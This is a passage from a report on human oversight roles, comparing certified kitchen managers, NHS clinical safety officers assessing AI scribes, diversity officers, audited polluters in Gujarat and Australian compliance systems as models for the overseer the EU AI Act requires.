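If certification does nothing and the gap in the 2006 study is purely a selection effect, the size of the gap depends on how well certification separates careful restaurants from careless ones.

| Restaurants with a certified manager | Outbreak rate careless restaurants would need, to match the fivefold gap | To match a twofold gap |
|---|---|---|
| All careful ones, no careless ones | 5 times that of careful ones | 2 times |
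| 90% of careful ones, 27% of careless ones | More than 20 times | 3 times |

The second row assumes that 70% of restaurants are careful. A twentyfold difference in risk seems too large, so selection alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold gap. But the study is small, so the true gap could be only twofold, and careless restaurants could easily have two or three times as many outbreaks. In the same data, sit-down restaurants had five times the odds of an outbreak as other restaurants, although Hedberg and colleagues think that health departments may detect outbreaks there more easily.

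In Boston, restaurants whose managers volunteered for the course had scored 74 beforehand, slightly below the 77 of those that sent nobody. The volunteers therefore did not come from cleaner kitchens, which is some evidence against a strong selection effect. They may still have been more determined to improve, which the earlier scores would not show.

Selection bias is probably stronger in states that require certification. Without a mandate, a well-run café may lack a certified manager because the owner saw no need for one. Where certification is required, an owner who goes without a certified manager is breaking the law and may ignore other rules too. Comparing restaurants within such a state therefore measures the owner's respect for the law as well as the manager's effect.

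## Clinical safety officers and AI in the National Health Service

Clinical safety officers in England's National Health Service (NHS) oversee software, including a growing number of AI tools, whereas kitchen managers oversee food, which an inspector can see and a laboratory can test. Their post is the closest existing one to the overseer that the AI Act will require. The rules behind it date from 2009, so researchers can check how organisations have responded to them.

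### What the standard requires

Two national standards govern the clinical safety of health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. DCB0160 covers hospitals, general practices and social care providers, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Each deployer must make its own assessment, even if a neighbouring hospital has already assessed the same product, as Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025).

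The deployer must name a clinical safety officer. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health providers in England, says the officer must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration and training in digital clinical safety. The officer oversees a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm a patient and what the organisation does about each, and a clinical safety case report, which presents the argument and evidence that the product is safe to use in that organisation. The officer judges whether the evidence is good enough, but top management remains accountable for the software.

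DCB0160 is stricter about expertise than the AI Act, but CQC's list of requirements does not include independence or a minimum number of hours.

The law also requires NHS bodies only to "have regard to" the standards, so they must take them seriously but have some room to depart from them. NHS England expects future versions to be made under newer powers, so that organisations "must comply" with them. A law in force since February 2026 allows this stricter duty to cover IT suppliers too.

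### Assessing an AI scribe

Suppose a general practice with four doctors wants an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note and often the referral letter. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* puts naming a clinical safety officer first, so one of the GPs takes the training and accepts the post. She asks the supplier for its DCB0129 file, including the hazard log. If the supplier has no such file, the practice should look for another product.

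She then works out with her colleagues what could go wrong in their practice. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues note in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (2026) that clinicians have reported scribes confusing "did" with "did not". In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey from August 2025, 45 of 141 GPs who used scribes saw errors often or always, and 20 reported errors with significant or critical implications. Errors were most frequent in consultations with several people present, complicated histories or conversations in other languages. A practice where many patients bring a relative to interpret should therefore rate the risk higher than one where few do.

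Part of the practice's hazard log might look like this.

| Hazard | Possible harm | Control | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scribe drops the "not" from "did not faint" | Another doctor acts on a symptom the patient never had | The GP reads each note before saving it | Compare a sample of notes with what the patient said |
| The scribe omits a symptom mentioned at the end | Nobody follows up a warning sign | The GP repeats important symptoms aloud | Same sample |
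| A GP pastes a note into the wrong record | A patient gets the wrong treatment | Choose a scribe that connects to the record system | Count corrections to records |
| The scribe suggests a diagnosis, though the practice bought it for notes | The GP overlooks an alternative | Switch the function off and train staff | Ask GPs what they use it for |

For each hazard, the officer estimates how severe the harm would be and how much risk remains once the control is in place. She writes the safety case, and the partners who own the practice decide whether to accept the remaining risk. A few volunteers then try the scribe before everyone else does. One Care's *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) in General Practice* (2025), a toolkit from a federation of practices around Bristol, recommends reviewing the hazard log weekly at first and at least fortnightly afterwards. The officer should also review the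 log when the software's capabilities change.

Much of this depends on the first control in the table, the GP's check of each note. The GP checks a single note at the end of a short appointment, and a fluent note with a missing "not" is easy to approve. The officer has to find out whether her colleagues catch such errors, and the software may make that difficult. According to One Care, several common scribes keep no audio recording. Most also delete the transcript once the GP has copied the note into the record, according to Londonwide LMCs, which represents London's GPs. The officer may therefore have nothing to compare her sample of notes with, unless she arranges some recordings in advance with patients' consent.

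Fewer outsiders now check AI scribes. The medical devices regulator published guidance on scribes in July 2026, and NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to NHS leaders, explains that some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. NHS England also keeps a register of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. For a simple scribe, the practice's clinical safety officer may be the only person outside the company who examines the argument that it is safe.

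### Seven in ten tools without a safety file

In early 2025 Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests, which public bodies must answer, to 239 NHS organisations. These were the trusts, which run hospitals, ambulances and other services, and the integrated care boards, which plan and pay for care in each region. They asked how many digital tools each organisation used and how many of those tools had the two safety files.

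Of the 204 organisations that replied, 178 gave a number, for a total of 14,747 deployments. A product in use at ten trusts counts ten times, since each trust must assess it. A tool was "fully assured" if both the supplier's file and the organisation's own file existed. Across the 147 organisations with enough data, the median share of fully assured tools was 25.6%. Thirteen organisations had fully assured every tool, and 16 had fully assured none.

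| | Trusts (without ambulance trusts) | Regional boards | All organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of tools fully assured, per organisation | 24.5% | 43.2% | 25.6% |
| All tools: both files | 16.7% | 39.8% | 17.3% |
| All tools: supplier's file only | 8.2% | 35.5% | 8.7% |
| All tools: organisation's own file only | 4.7% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| All tools: neither file | 71.3% | 15.6% | 70.1% |

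The columns do not add up to exactly 100% because not every organisation answered every question. The 70.1% comes from 8,536 deployments at 143 organisations. If the other reported deployments were similar, more than 10,000 in total had no documented assurance. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reported that the chair of a national council of clinical safety officers called the findings "alarming" but not surprising.

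Trusts with more tools tended to assure a smaller share of them. The average trust had both files for 32.3% of its tools, but the figure for all trusts' tools combined was 16.7%, because trusts with more tools count for more in the combined figure. Officers with many tools to assure may have run out of time.

The way trusts count their tools could produce the same pattern. One trust reported three tools and another more than a thousand, and one organisation claimed that only its "five core" patient record systems came under the standard. Suppose a trust has 100 tools and has assured 20. If it counts them all, it reports 20% assured. If it counts only the 25 most important, including those 20, it reports 80%. Oskrochi and colleagues reasonably conclude that the true gap is probably wider than the one they report.

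A missing safety file does not prove that a tool is dangerous or that nobody considered its risks. The officers' council argued in 2024 that software which has run for years without trouble probably carries less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues respond with examples of faults that went unnoticed for years. From 2009 to 2016, a coding error in one version of QRISK2, a calculator GPs use to estimate the risk of heart disease, gave wrong scores to more than 260,000 people. The case is a good reason not to rely on a clean record, though it doesn't show that a safety file would have exposed the error.

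A file also does not prove that anyone did the work well. The researchers did not assess quality, and they know of safety cases that were barely altered templates or copies from another organisation. They also collected no data on harm to patients, so the study covers only the officer's activity. Two of its four authors sell clinical safety services and would gain if the NHS bought more, but the counts came from the organisations themselves, which had little reason to exaggerate their failings.

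### One officer, a hundred tools

A follow-up paper, *Unfit for the future?* (BMJ Innovations, August 2026), used the same requests to examine how much time officers had and why compliance was so low. According to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, 163 organisations gave figures for officers' hours. According to EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation*, the mean was 1.1 full-time posts per organisation and the median 1.0. Trusts averaged 1.3 posts and regional boards 0.4.

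These figures probably overstate the time available, because most officers did the job alongside other duties. Twenty-two organisations could not say how much time the work took. Eleven had made it part of the job of a senior leader, such as the chief nurse, who has the authority to stop a purchase but little time to read a hazard log.

Even at face value, these staffing figures leave little time for each tool. The average trust in the 2025 study had 107 tools. At 1,600 working hours a year per post, 1.3 posts would provide about 19 hours a year per tool to run the hazard workshop, write the safety case, review incidents and reassess updates. The average board had eight tools, so 0.4 posts would provide about 79 hours a year for each.

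The researchers drew four connected reasons for low compliance from the organisations' comments: staff understood the standards poorly, governance was immature, checks happened late or not at all, and organisations treated the officer's work as an extra duty. One organisation's purchasing process did not ask suppliers for their safety file. Another reviewed older systems only after a serious incident or an upgrade. Some organisations refused to answer, citing exemptions meant for crime prevention or health and safety. The researchers took this as a sign that these organisations did not know what clinical safety meant.

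Neither BMJ Group nor EMJ reports a test of whether organisations with more officer time complied better, although the researchers had both figures for many of the same organisations. Boards had about four times as many officer hours per tool as trusts, and had written their own safety case for about 42% of their tools, compared with 21% at trusts. This fits the idea that more officer time improves compliance, but the comparison is rough because boards and trusts do different work, and some board officers also spend hours helping general practices.

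The same comparison suggests that time is not the whole explanation. Boards held the supplier's file for about 75% of their tools, whereas trusts held it for 25%. A trust can get the file without another clinician, because it can request it by email and refuse to sign the contract until it arrives. The trust does need a purchasing department that asks for the file and an officer who hears about the purchase beforehand.

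A proper test would have to divide each organisation's officer hours by its number of tools, since large trusts have more of both. It would also face a selection effect, because a good officer could lower a trust's percentage of assured tools by finding unlisted ones. Suppose a trust lists 20 tools and has assured ten, or 50%. A new officer finds 80 unlisted tools and assures 20 of them. The trust now has three times as many safety cases, but its rate has fallen to 30%. Researchers could avoid this by using purchasing records to count only tools bought after a certain date.

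### Scribes in general practice

Both studies left out general practices, which are much smaller than trusts and often have fewer than 50 staff. Nobody knows how many practices have a clinical safety officer or a safety case for their scribe.

A practice could easily miss the duty because the official entry for the standard, NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), lists hospitals, maternity, mental health, community and urgent care as its settings, but not general practice. CQC's expectations are clearer, and its inspectors look for a responsible officer, a hazard log and risk assessments for AI tools. They also check audits or incident records for signs that people are overseeing the output. A practice without the expertise may seek advice from the body that commissions its services, its primary care network (a group of neighbouring practices) or a private company.

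Many GPs already use AI scribes. Derksen and colleagues surveyed 598 UK GPs in September and October 2025, and 40% were current users. Weighting the sample to match the sex and job roles of England's GPs raised the estimate to 43%. The participants came from a market research panel that was younger and more male than the profession. *Ambient AI in primary care* reported a figure of 14% among 1,003 GPs surveyed a few weeks earlier through a different online panel. Such a large gap is more likely to reflect who answered than a sudden rise in use, so the true share is uncertain.

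How GPs chose their scribe matters more for oversight. Among current users, 63% cited a colleague's recommendation, 26% said the practice had commissioned the tool and 13% said a regional board or health board had. GPs could give several reasons, but at least 60% mentioned neither the practice nor a board. Current and past users together named 34 products. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* found a similar pattern for AI tools in general. Of 2,108 GPs, 28% used AI tools, and more than half of those users had obtained at least one themselves.

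A safety officer can't assess a tool if she doesn't know a colleague is using it. In a practice of four doctors, she might find out in casual conversation more easily than she would in a hospital. But if each doctor has picked a different AI scribe, she has four safety cases to write. Persuading them to agree on one product would probably improve safety more than any of the paperwork, and she would need authority over fellow doctors, some of whom may own the practice.

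Some GPs also use scribes for work that a note-taking tool's safety case would not cover. Of the 216 current users who described what they did, 20 used the scribe to help with clinical decisions, such as suggesting possible diagnoses. An officer could discover this by asking colleagues how they use the scribe, but not by reading the supplier's file alone.

Official warnings seem to have had a limited effect. According to Surrey and Sussex LMCs, another body that represents GPs, NHS England told organisations in June 2025 not to use scribes that failed its standards, and made the practice or individual clinician liable if they did. Of the 136 past users in the survey by Derksen and colleagues, 12 had stopped because of an official communication, 38 because of legal and liability worries, and another 44 because their practice didn't support them. Some current users will have ignored the notice,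 but others presumably had a compliant product and no reason to stop.

### Lending practices an officer or a file

Several regions have tried to spare practices from doing the whole job alone. *AI Scribes for Primary Care*, published by North East London ICB, the regional board, describes a single hazard log that collects risks from all participating practices. Londonwide LMCs lists what other London boards offer, and One Care describes a scheme it runs with seven boards in the South West.

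| Region | What practices get | What they still do |
|---|---|---|
| North East London | A pooled hazard log and a shared data protection assessment | Pay £100, complete their own DCB0160 file and review it regularly |
| North Central London | Help from the board's clinical safety officers | Complete their own DCB0160 file |
| North West London | Example DCB0160 files for three scribes | Adapt the example |
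| South West England | A toolkit, safety guidance and a discussion board | Create a hazard log and review it |

Sharing a safety case between practices would take much less officer time than writing one for each. Suppose a board covers 150 practices and has 0.4 of an officer post, or 640 hours a year. If the officer did nothing else, each practice would get about four hours. If a good safety case for a scribe takes 40 hours, writing one for every practice would take 6,000 hours. Writing one common file and spending three hours adapting it to each practice would take 490 hours.

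Pooling also helps to find rare errors. In the North East London pilot, 42 practices tried the same scribe for six months with two users each. If each user wrote 50 notes a week, the group would produce 4,200 notes a week. An error that occurs once in 4,000 notes would turn up about once a week across the group, but only about once in 40 weeks at any one practice, where it would look like a one-off. Pooling works only if GPs notice and report the errors.

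A practice could sign the common file without reading it. Oskrochi and colleagues describe such borrowed safety cases as a way of seeming to meet the standard without achieving its purpose. A common file can cover the errors the scribe makes everywhere, but not the risks specific to one practice, such as pasting notes by hand, relying on locum doctors who missed the training or having many patients who speak Bengali. The North East London pilot guarded against this to some extent by requiring each practice to complete its own file and planning a review of the hazards after three to six months.

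Sharing can also make it unclear who is responsible. A national strategy reported by Healthcare Leader asks boards to identify safety officers to support general practice and to complete DCB0160 documents themselves, but CQC expects the practice to have a responsible officer and a hazard log. Chueng's *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care* also advises practices to appoint a lead and have that person trained as a clinical safety officer. A practice and its board may each assume that the other has checked the scribe.

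None of these schemes has shown that its practices have safer notes. One Care asks practices to track the quality of consultations, clinicians' burnout and time saved, but not errors in the notes. Neither *How are GPs using AI?* nor the two scribe surveys compared practices with and without an officer.

### A failed role or an unenforced duty

More than fifteen years after the standards began, NHS England counts thousands of trained clinical safety officers, yet about 70% of the tools in the 2025 study had no documented assurance. One could conclude that the role has failed, because writing the safety file is the most basic part of the officer's work. If naming an officer does not produce even that file, it seems unlikely to prevent harm.

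The other reading is that the NHS never properly tried the role. No central body monitors compliance, and participants in NHS England's 2025 focus groups consistently described the existing means of securing it as insufficient. Officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it done alone online. Oskrochi and colleagues, who have worked in the field, add that officers need the confidence to challenge senior managers during a purchase, which is difficult for inexperienced officers.

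The second reading explains more of the evidence, including the missing supplier files, which organisations could have obtained without an officer, and the better record of boards, whose officers had more time per tool. The 13 organisations with complete files, including a trust with 50 tools, show that compliance is feasible, although some of the 13 may have counted their tools narrowly.

But this reading can excuse almost any bad result, which makes it convenient for anyone who believes in the role. Supporting it would require evidence that organisations with adequate time, training and enforcement do better. The 2025 and 2026 studies identified no such organisations. They also offer no evidence that a complete set of safety files makes patients safer, so even full compliance would leave open whether the role improves safety.

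Under both readings, telling a small practice to name an officer, without giving that person time or checking the result, is unlikely to achieve more than the appointment itself. The NHS took this approach with organisations that have thousands of staff, purchasing departments and, on average, a full-time officer, and most of the paperwork is still missing. A practice of four doctors has fewer resources, though its staff know at least as much about what their colleagues are doing.

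In a consultation that closed on 11 September 2026, NHS England asked whether to keep the requirement for a clinical safety officer and how to support smaller organisations. It listed protected time as one kind of support that officers might need. It also raised the possibility of opening the post to people who are not registered health or care professionals. A practice manager could then take it on, which would ease the shortage in small practices. But a manager is less likely than a GP to understand when and why a missing "not" in a note matters.

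AI scribes would allow a better test of the role than most of the cases so far, because errors in notes are far more common than accidents or outbreaks. A region could draw lots to decide which practices get a shared officer first, as with the Swedish safety representatives' visits. Reviewers who did not know which practices had an officer would then compare a sample of notes with recordings of the consultations.

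If 5% of notes contain an error that could affect care and the officer halves that rate, researchers would need about 900 independent notes per group, as in the earlier example of incidents in small firms. Notes from the same practice resemble one another, so a realistic trial might need about 75 practices per group with 30 notes from each. The pilots in North East London and around Bristol reached 93 practices between them, so two or three regions working together could recruit enough. Patients would have to agree to the recordings, and doctors who know they are being recorded may check their notes more carefully than usual. Actors posing as patients and following a fixed script would avoid the consent problem and give reviewers an exact record of what the note should contain.

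## Independence, expertise, capture and appointments on paper

The table compares the older roles with the overseer that the EU's AI Act will require. Where rules differ between countries, the row lists the country.

| Role | Who appoints | Who can remove the holder | Required training | Time | Power to stop work | Outside body | Strongest evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI overseer (EU) | Firm using the system | Firm, with no special protection | "Necessary" training, no exam | No minimum | Can override the system, but the owner can reverse this | National authorities | None yet |
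| Data protection officer (EU) | Organisation | Organisation, but not for doing the job | Expert knowledge | No minimum | None, advises only | Data protection authority | Opinions of officers and organisations |
| Safety representative (Sweden) | Union or staff | Union | 40-hour course | Paid, no cap | Yes, if lives are in danger | Work Environment Authority, union | British factories: 4% to 54% fewer injuries where workers had a say |
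| Competent person (Britain) | Employer | Employer, but not for doing the job | Enough for the task, no certificate | "Adequate" | None | Labour inspectors | None that isolates the role |
| Construction coordinator (EU) | Client | Client | Varies by country | No minimum | None, must persuade | Labour inspectors | Opinions in the industry; accident figures inconclusive |
| Safety delegate (Germany) | Employer | Employer, but not for doing the job | Voluntary | No minimum | None | Accident insurer | Delegates' own opinions |
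| Certified kitchen manager (US) | Restaurant | Restaurant | Exam | Present whenever open, under the newest model rules | Can correct staff, not the owner | Health inspectors | 32% of restaurants with an outbreak had one, against 71% of others |
| Clinical safety officer (England) | Health organisation | Health organisation | Senior clinician with a short course | No minimum | None, management decides | Care Quality Commission | None; most tools lack safety files |

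Every holder except the Swedish representative is appointed by the organisation they oversee or, on a building site, by the customer who wants the building finished. The Swedish representative is also the only one who can stop work against the employer's wishes. The evidence is strongest for the kitchen manager, who is the only one who must pass an exam. But the last column partly reflects what is easy to measure, because researchers can count outbreaks of food poisoning, while nobody counts the job applicants a ranking tool wrongly rejected.

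The seven older roles differ in almost every way, so comparing them cannot show which feature matters. Studies of other kinds of overseer are more useful for this because they compared hundreds of organisations in the same field.

### Posts created to be seen

Firms may appoint an overseer mainly to look compliant. Lauren Edelman, an American scholar of organisations and law, explained in 1992 how this happens, using employers' responses to the US Civil Rights Act, which banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it. According to *Organizations and Law* (2024), a summary of her work by the podcast Talking About Organizations, employers have to work out compliance for themselves when a law is ambiguous, constrains their procedures and provides only weak enforcement. They may then create something visible, such as a new office or post. If it survives a legal challenge, or never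 faces one, other employers copy it.

In 1999, Edelman and two co-authors described a similar process for grievance procedures. Employers believed that having a procedure would protect them from liability, even if it did little about discrimination. Some judges then accepted the procedure as evidence of reasonable effort, though others still held the employer liable. In this way, employers' idea of compliance can become the legal standard.

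Article 26 of the AI Act fits the first two of Edelman's conditions. It leaves competence, training and authority undefined, and it requires firms to assign people to oversight rather than achieve a particular result. Nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will enforce it. If they are lax, firms will probably copy whichever template first passes an inspection, whether or not it catches errors.

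A firm of nine has less reason to appoint an overseer for show, because few outsiders are looking. The recruitment agency might name one because a client requires a name on a questionnaire, but in such a firm an overseer in name only probably results more often from neglect. The owner takes the role seriously but gives the office manager no hours for it. Stricter inspection is the obvious remedy for appointments made for show, but a neglected overseer may mainly need time and help.

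### Does giving someone responsibility change anything?

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, tested whether such posts affect workplace diversity or are purely symbolic. They combined the workforce reports that 708 private American workplaces had filed with the government between 1971 and 2002 with interviews about which diversity programmes each workplace had introduced and when. They then estimated how the odds that a manager was a white woman, a Black woman or a Black man changed after each programme began.

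| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Affirmative action plan (yearly written hiring goals) | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity training for managers | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |

Making somebody responsible had more effect than training managers. Training worked better in workplaces that had a plan, a committee or full-time staff, though the improvement was clear only for white women. These results count against the view that offices created in response to law are always merely symbolic.

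In the average workplace that appointed full-time diversity staff, white women's share of managers rose from 15.7% to 17.1%, Black women's from 1.4% to 1.6% and Black men's from 2.1% to 2.4%. These gains were modest in absolute terms, adding up to about two people in a workplace with 100 managers.

Unlike most research on the older roles, the study takes its outcome from official returns and compares each workplace with its own past. But an apparent effect of the officer could still come from a change in management's attitudes. For example, a new chief executive who cares about diversity may appoint an officer and promote more women in the same year. Kalev and colleagues adjusted for lawsuits and for the make-up of top management, which deals with only part of this problem.

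An earlier study by Edelman and Petterson, which they cite, suggests that such a post helps when its holder gets the organisation to take other measures. Equal opportunity departments did not increase diversity on their own, but they expanded recruitment programmes aimed at women and minorities, and those programmes did increase it.

The result transfers poorly to small organisations. The workplaces had 702 employees on average, and only employers with more than 100 staff, or government contractors with more than 50, had to file the reports. The researchers also counted only full-time diversity staff, whereas a firm of nine could only appoint someone to do the job alongside other duties.

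The affirmative action plans are a closer match to the AI overseer. Federal rules required contractors to make a staff member responsible for the plan, with "authority, resources, support of and access to top management", wording similar to Article 26. The plans had smaller effects than full-time staff. The comparison is loose, because a plan involves more than an officer and many contractors failed to write or update theirs. But it gives some reason to expect less from a duty added to somebody's existing job than from a dedicated post.

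An outsider can find out whether a post is symbolic by asking what the holder last changed and who knows about it. *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?* (Parker and Nielsen, 2006) describes an Australian case in which a company's claims about its compliance officer did not hold up under questioning. The mortgage company Wizard had run an advertisement that broke consumer law. Its letters and written evidence gave the judge the impression that a full-time compliance officer now supervised a proper programme. Lawyers' questioning of two senior managers in court revealed that compliance was only one part of the job of the head of risk management, who also dealt with two other sets of rules and had no legal qualifications. Wizard never showed the court the written programme.

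Discovering this in a large company took a trial, but an inspector could learn as much in a firm of nine by asking a recruiter who oversees the ranking tool and when that person last overrode a ranking.

### Who pays the checker

Someone in an oversight role who has time and skill may still tell the owner what the owner wants to hear. The clearest evidence on how pay affects this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law requires heavily polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. All the plants were small or medium-sized by Indian standards, with less than about $2 million invested.

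The experiment combined four changes. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the pollution readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors whose figures matched the engineers' earned more.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit when the true level was above it. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Under the new arrangement, the share of false passes fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. The plants also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their emissions were lower than the other plants' by about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. The experiment therefore tracked the effect as far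 as reduced harm, which nearly all the research on the older roles did not do.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements in the same year, and they reported more truthfully where the central fund paid them. Their honesty therefore depended heavily on who chose, paid and checked them. Expertise and formal safeguards were not enough to ensure truthful reporting in Gujarat. Every audit team had four members with degrees in relevant sciences, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Auditors caught cheating could lose their licence. These safeguards resemble proposals for external data protection officers, such as a limit on the number of clients.

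Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. A small firm can likewise compare a shared officer's fee with the cost of the work. If somebody offers to act as AI overseer for €20 a month and an hour of skilled work costs €80, the firm is buying fifteen minutes a month.

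The central fund paid 45,000 rupees for each independent audit, nearly twice the usual price. The experiment cannot show whether changing who pays would have been enough, because Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without the repeat measurements, for instance, a plant could have bribed its assigned auditor.

Most of the differences between these auditors and an employee who oversees an AI system make capture harder to prevent in the employee's case. An auditor who annoys a plant's managers loses one client, whereas the recruitment agency's office manager could lose her whole income by annoying the owner. An auditor could be moved to another plant by lot, but nobody can reassign the office manager to another employer. Even if an industry association paid for the half-day a week she spends on oversight, the owner would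 still pay the other 90% of her salary and decide on her promotion.

Capture also has causes other than money. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An employee is far more involved than any auditor, because she likes her colleagues, wants the firm to do well and may have helped to choose the AI tool.

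Unlike the Gujarat auditors, who had a reason to become known for generous readings because other plants would then hire them, she doesn't compete for clients. She also sees the work every day and may care about the applicants she talks to. These are reasons to expect an employee to keep quiet about problems more often than to invent good results.

Finally, the engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading against a measurement taken at the same outlet about ten days later. Much of an overseer's work, such as judging whether a ranking was fair, cannot be checked this way.

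Among the older roles, Sweden's regional safety representatives and Austria's free prevention centres come closest to Gujarat's arrangement, because the firms do not pay them. Neither scheme has anything like Gujarat's repeat measurements, so a representative or adviser who was lenient with a firm would probably go unnoticed.

### The insider and the visitor

In a small firm, independence and expertise tend to belong to different people. The employee knows the work, including the shortcuts that are never written into procedures, but answers to the owner. An outside officer shared between firms knows the rules, has seen the same problem elsewhere and can usually risk annoying one client, but is rarely there. Gujarat's auditors spent about one day at a plant in each of three seasons and arranged the dates in advance, so a plant could run its filters on the day of the visit.

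To catch a problem, a person has to be there when it happens, recognise it and speak up. Suppose staff at a small workshop take the guard off a saw on one working day in ten. A visitor who comes three times a year has a 27% chance of being there on at least one such day. The other percentages in the table are invented to show how the three steps combine.

| | Present when it happens | Recognises it | Speaks up | Chance of catching it |
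|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 100% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Visitor, three days a year | 27% | 90% | 90% | 22% |
| Visitor with a complete record of events | 100% | 90% | 90% | 81% |

With these figures, the employee and the visitor do about equally well, for opposite reasons. More training could raise the share of cases the employee catches to at most 40%, because she speaks up about only 40% of the cases she recognises. More visits would help the visitor, but few small firms would pay for them.

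AI may differ from saws on the last row. A missing guard leaves no trace once somebody has put it back, whereas an AI system can record what it did. A shared officer in another city can examine every decision by reading the ranking tool's log, which Article 26 requires the agency to keep. For systems like this, being off site limits a shared officer much less than it limits a safety consultant.

The advantage disappears when the software keeps no full record, as with many AI scribes, or when the record omits what matters. A log does not show that the recruiter stopped reading applications below the tenth place, or that an employee pasted a client's file into a chatbot on her own phone. Someone at the next desk might notice this, but a visitor would not, even with a complete log.

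The two also need different knowledge. The programming experiment on hidden defects favours the insider, who knows the underlying work. But the office manager has seen at most one ranking tool fail, while a shared officer with 40 clients may have seen a dozen fail in different ways. The outsider is probably better at deciding what to look for, and the insider at judging whether a particular case is wrong.

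This suggests dividing the role. The shared officer would help set up the system, decide which checks to run and read the log, while an employee would watch how colleagues use the system and report to the officer. If the employee could raise a problem with the officer in confidence instead of confronting the owner, she might speak up 80% of the time, which would double her chance of catching the problem in the example to 40%. The officer, who has less to lose, would then take the problem to the owner.

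Confidentiality is hard to keep in such a small firm. If only one employee knows how the tool works, the owner will guess who complained. Dividing the role also creates the risk that each person assumes the other has checked, a risk already visible between general practices and their regional boards.

Small firms do not automatically end up with both an inside representative and a visiting one. Sweden's regional representatives, who visit small firms, had little time left to recruit representatives inside them. Nobody has compared the effects of having an insider, a visitor or both.

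The smallest firms have less choice about who takes the role. In a business with an owner and two assistants, it will normally be the owner. Giving the role to an assistant would add little except someone to blame. Only an outsider can give such a firm the second opinion it lacks.

### Whether anyone checks the overseer

The auditors in Gujarat became honest under an arrangement that included checks on their work. Organisations where little backing of this kind exists can help show whether internal posts generally need it. Parker and Nielsen asked 999 of Australia's largest businesses how they made sure they complied with competition and consumer law. The regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, had encouraged internal compliance systems since 1991, but it mostly waited for complaints and investigated few of them. In 2003–04 it received 48,724 complaints and enquiries,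 investigated 634 and took 20 to court.

About 14% of the businesses that answered the question had nobody working on this area of law, and another 45% had less than one full-time post. Some of these businesses may have had a compliance officer who covered several laws. The survey also included 21 yes-or-no questions about specific measures. It is harder to give a flattering answer to these than to a question about commitment.

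| Measure | Share of businesses that had it |
|---|---|
| Clear system for handling customers' complaints | 91% |
| Written compliance policy | 45% |
| Dedicated compliance function | 30% |
| Managers report regularly on compliance | 26% |
| Systematic outside audits for breaches | 17% |
| Disciplined an employee for a breach in the past five years | 12% |

Nearly half the businesses had a quarter or less of the measures, and only 6% had more than three quarters. Parker and Nielsen called the systems "partial, symbolic and half-hearted". Businesses adopted far more of the measures that customers would notice than of those that would reveal their own misconduct.

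After allowing for size and industry, businesses that the regulator had investigated did more training than others, held managers to account more, and were more likely to measure compliance and discipline staff. The investigation alone seemed to be enough for most of these differences. A formal requirement to set up or improve a system was linked to further gains only in measuring compliance and disciplining staff.

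The survey is decent evidence that attention from a regulator makes internal oversight more substantive, but it was carried out only once, so it cannot show what each business did before its investigation. Only about 20% of the businesses that the regulator's records listed as targets of enforcement replied, compared with 43% overall, and those with good practices to report were probably more likely to reply. The survey also relied on businesses' descriptions of their own systems. Even among these very large businesses, the bigger ones had fuller systems, so small firms presumably have less in place, although they may also need less.

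The American diversity study supports the same conclusion with a better design. After a federal review of a contractor's compliance, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by 8%, as did the odds for Black men, with no clear change for Black women. This effect was in addition to that of any diversity staff at the workplace. For two of the three groups, an outside review had a somewhat smaller effect than a full-time post, but it does not require the employer to pay an annual salary.

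Internal systems can be of some use without a regulator. *Compliance Management Systems* (2021), a research handbook chapter reviewing studies from several industries, reports that firms with certain types of system had fewer violations, though the effects were rather modest. It concludes that large organisations need suitable attitudes among managers as well as a system.

Parker and Nielsen describe a cartel among fire-protection companies in Queensland that shows how little a compliance programme may achieve when nobody makes sure it reaches the right people. Two of the companies had compliance manuals, and their parent company's lawyer trained managers in Brisbane in late 1995. One manager who was attending the cartel's meetings missed the training and kept going to the meetings until May 1997. The managers who attended the training said nothing to the lawyer about the cartel.

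Inspection gives small firms little financial reason to appoint a safety delegate. In Germany, a delegate costs about €1,100 a year and the maximum fine for not appointing one is €10,000, so an owner who cared only about money would appoint one only if the chance of being caught each year were above 11%. If inspectors came only once in fifty years, as in small Swedish firms, the fine would have to be €55,000 to match that cost.

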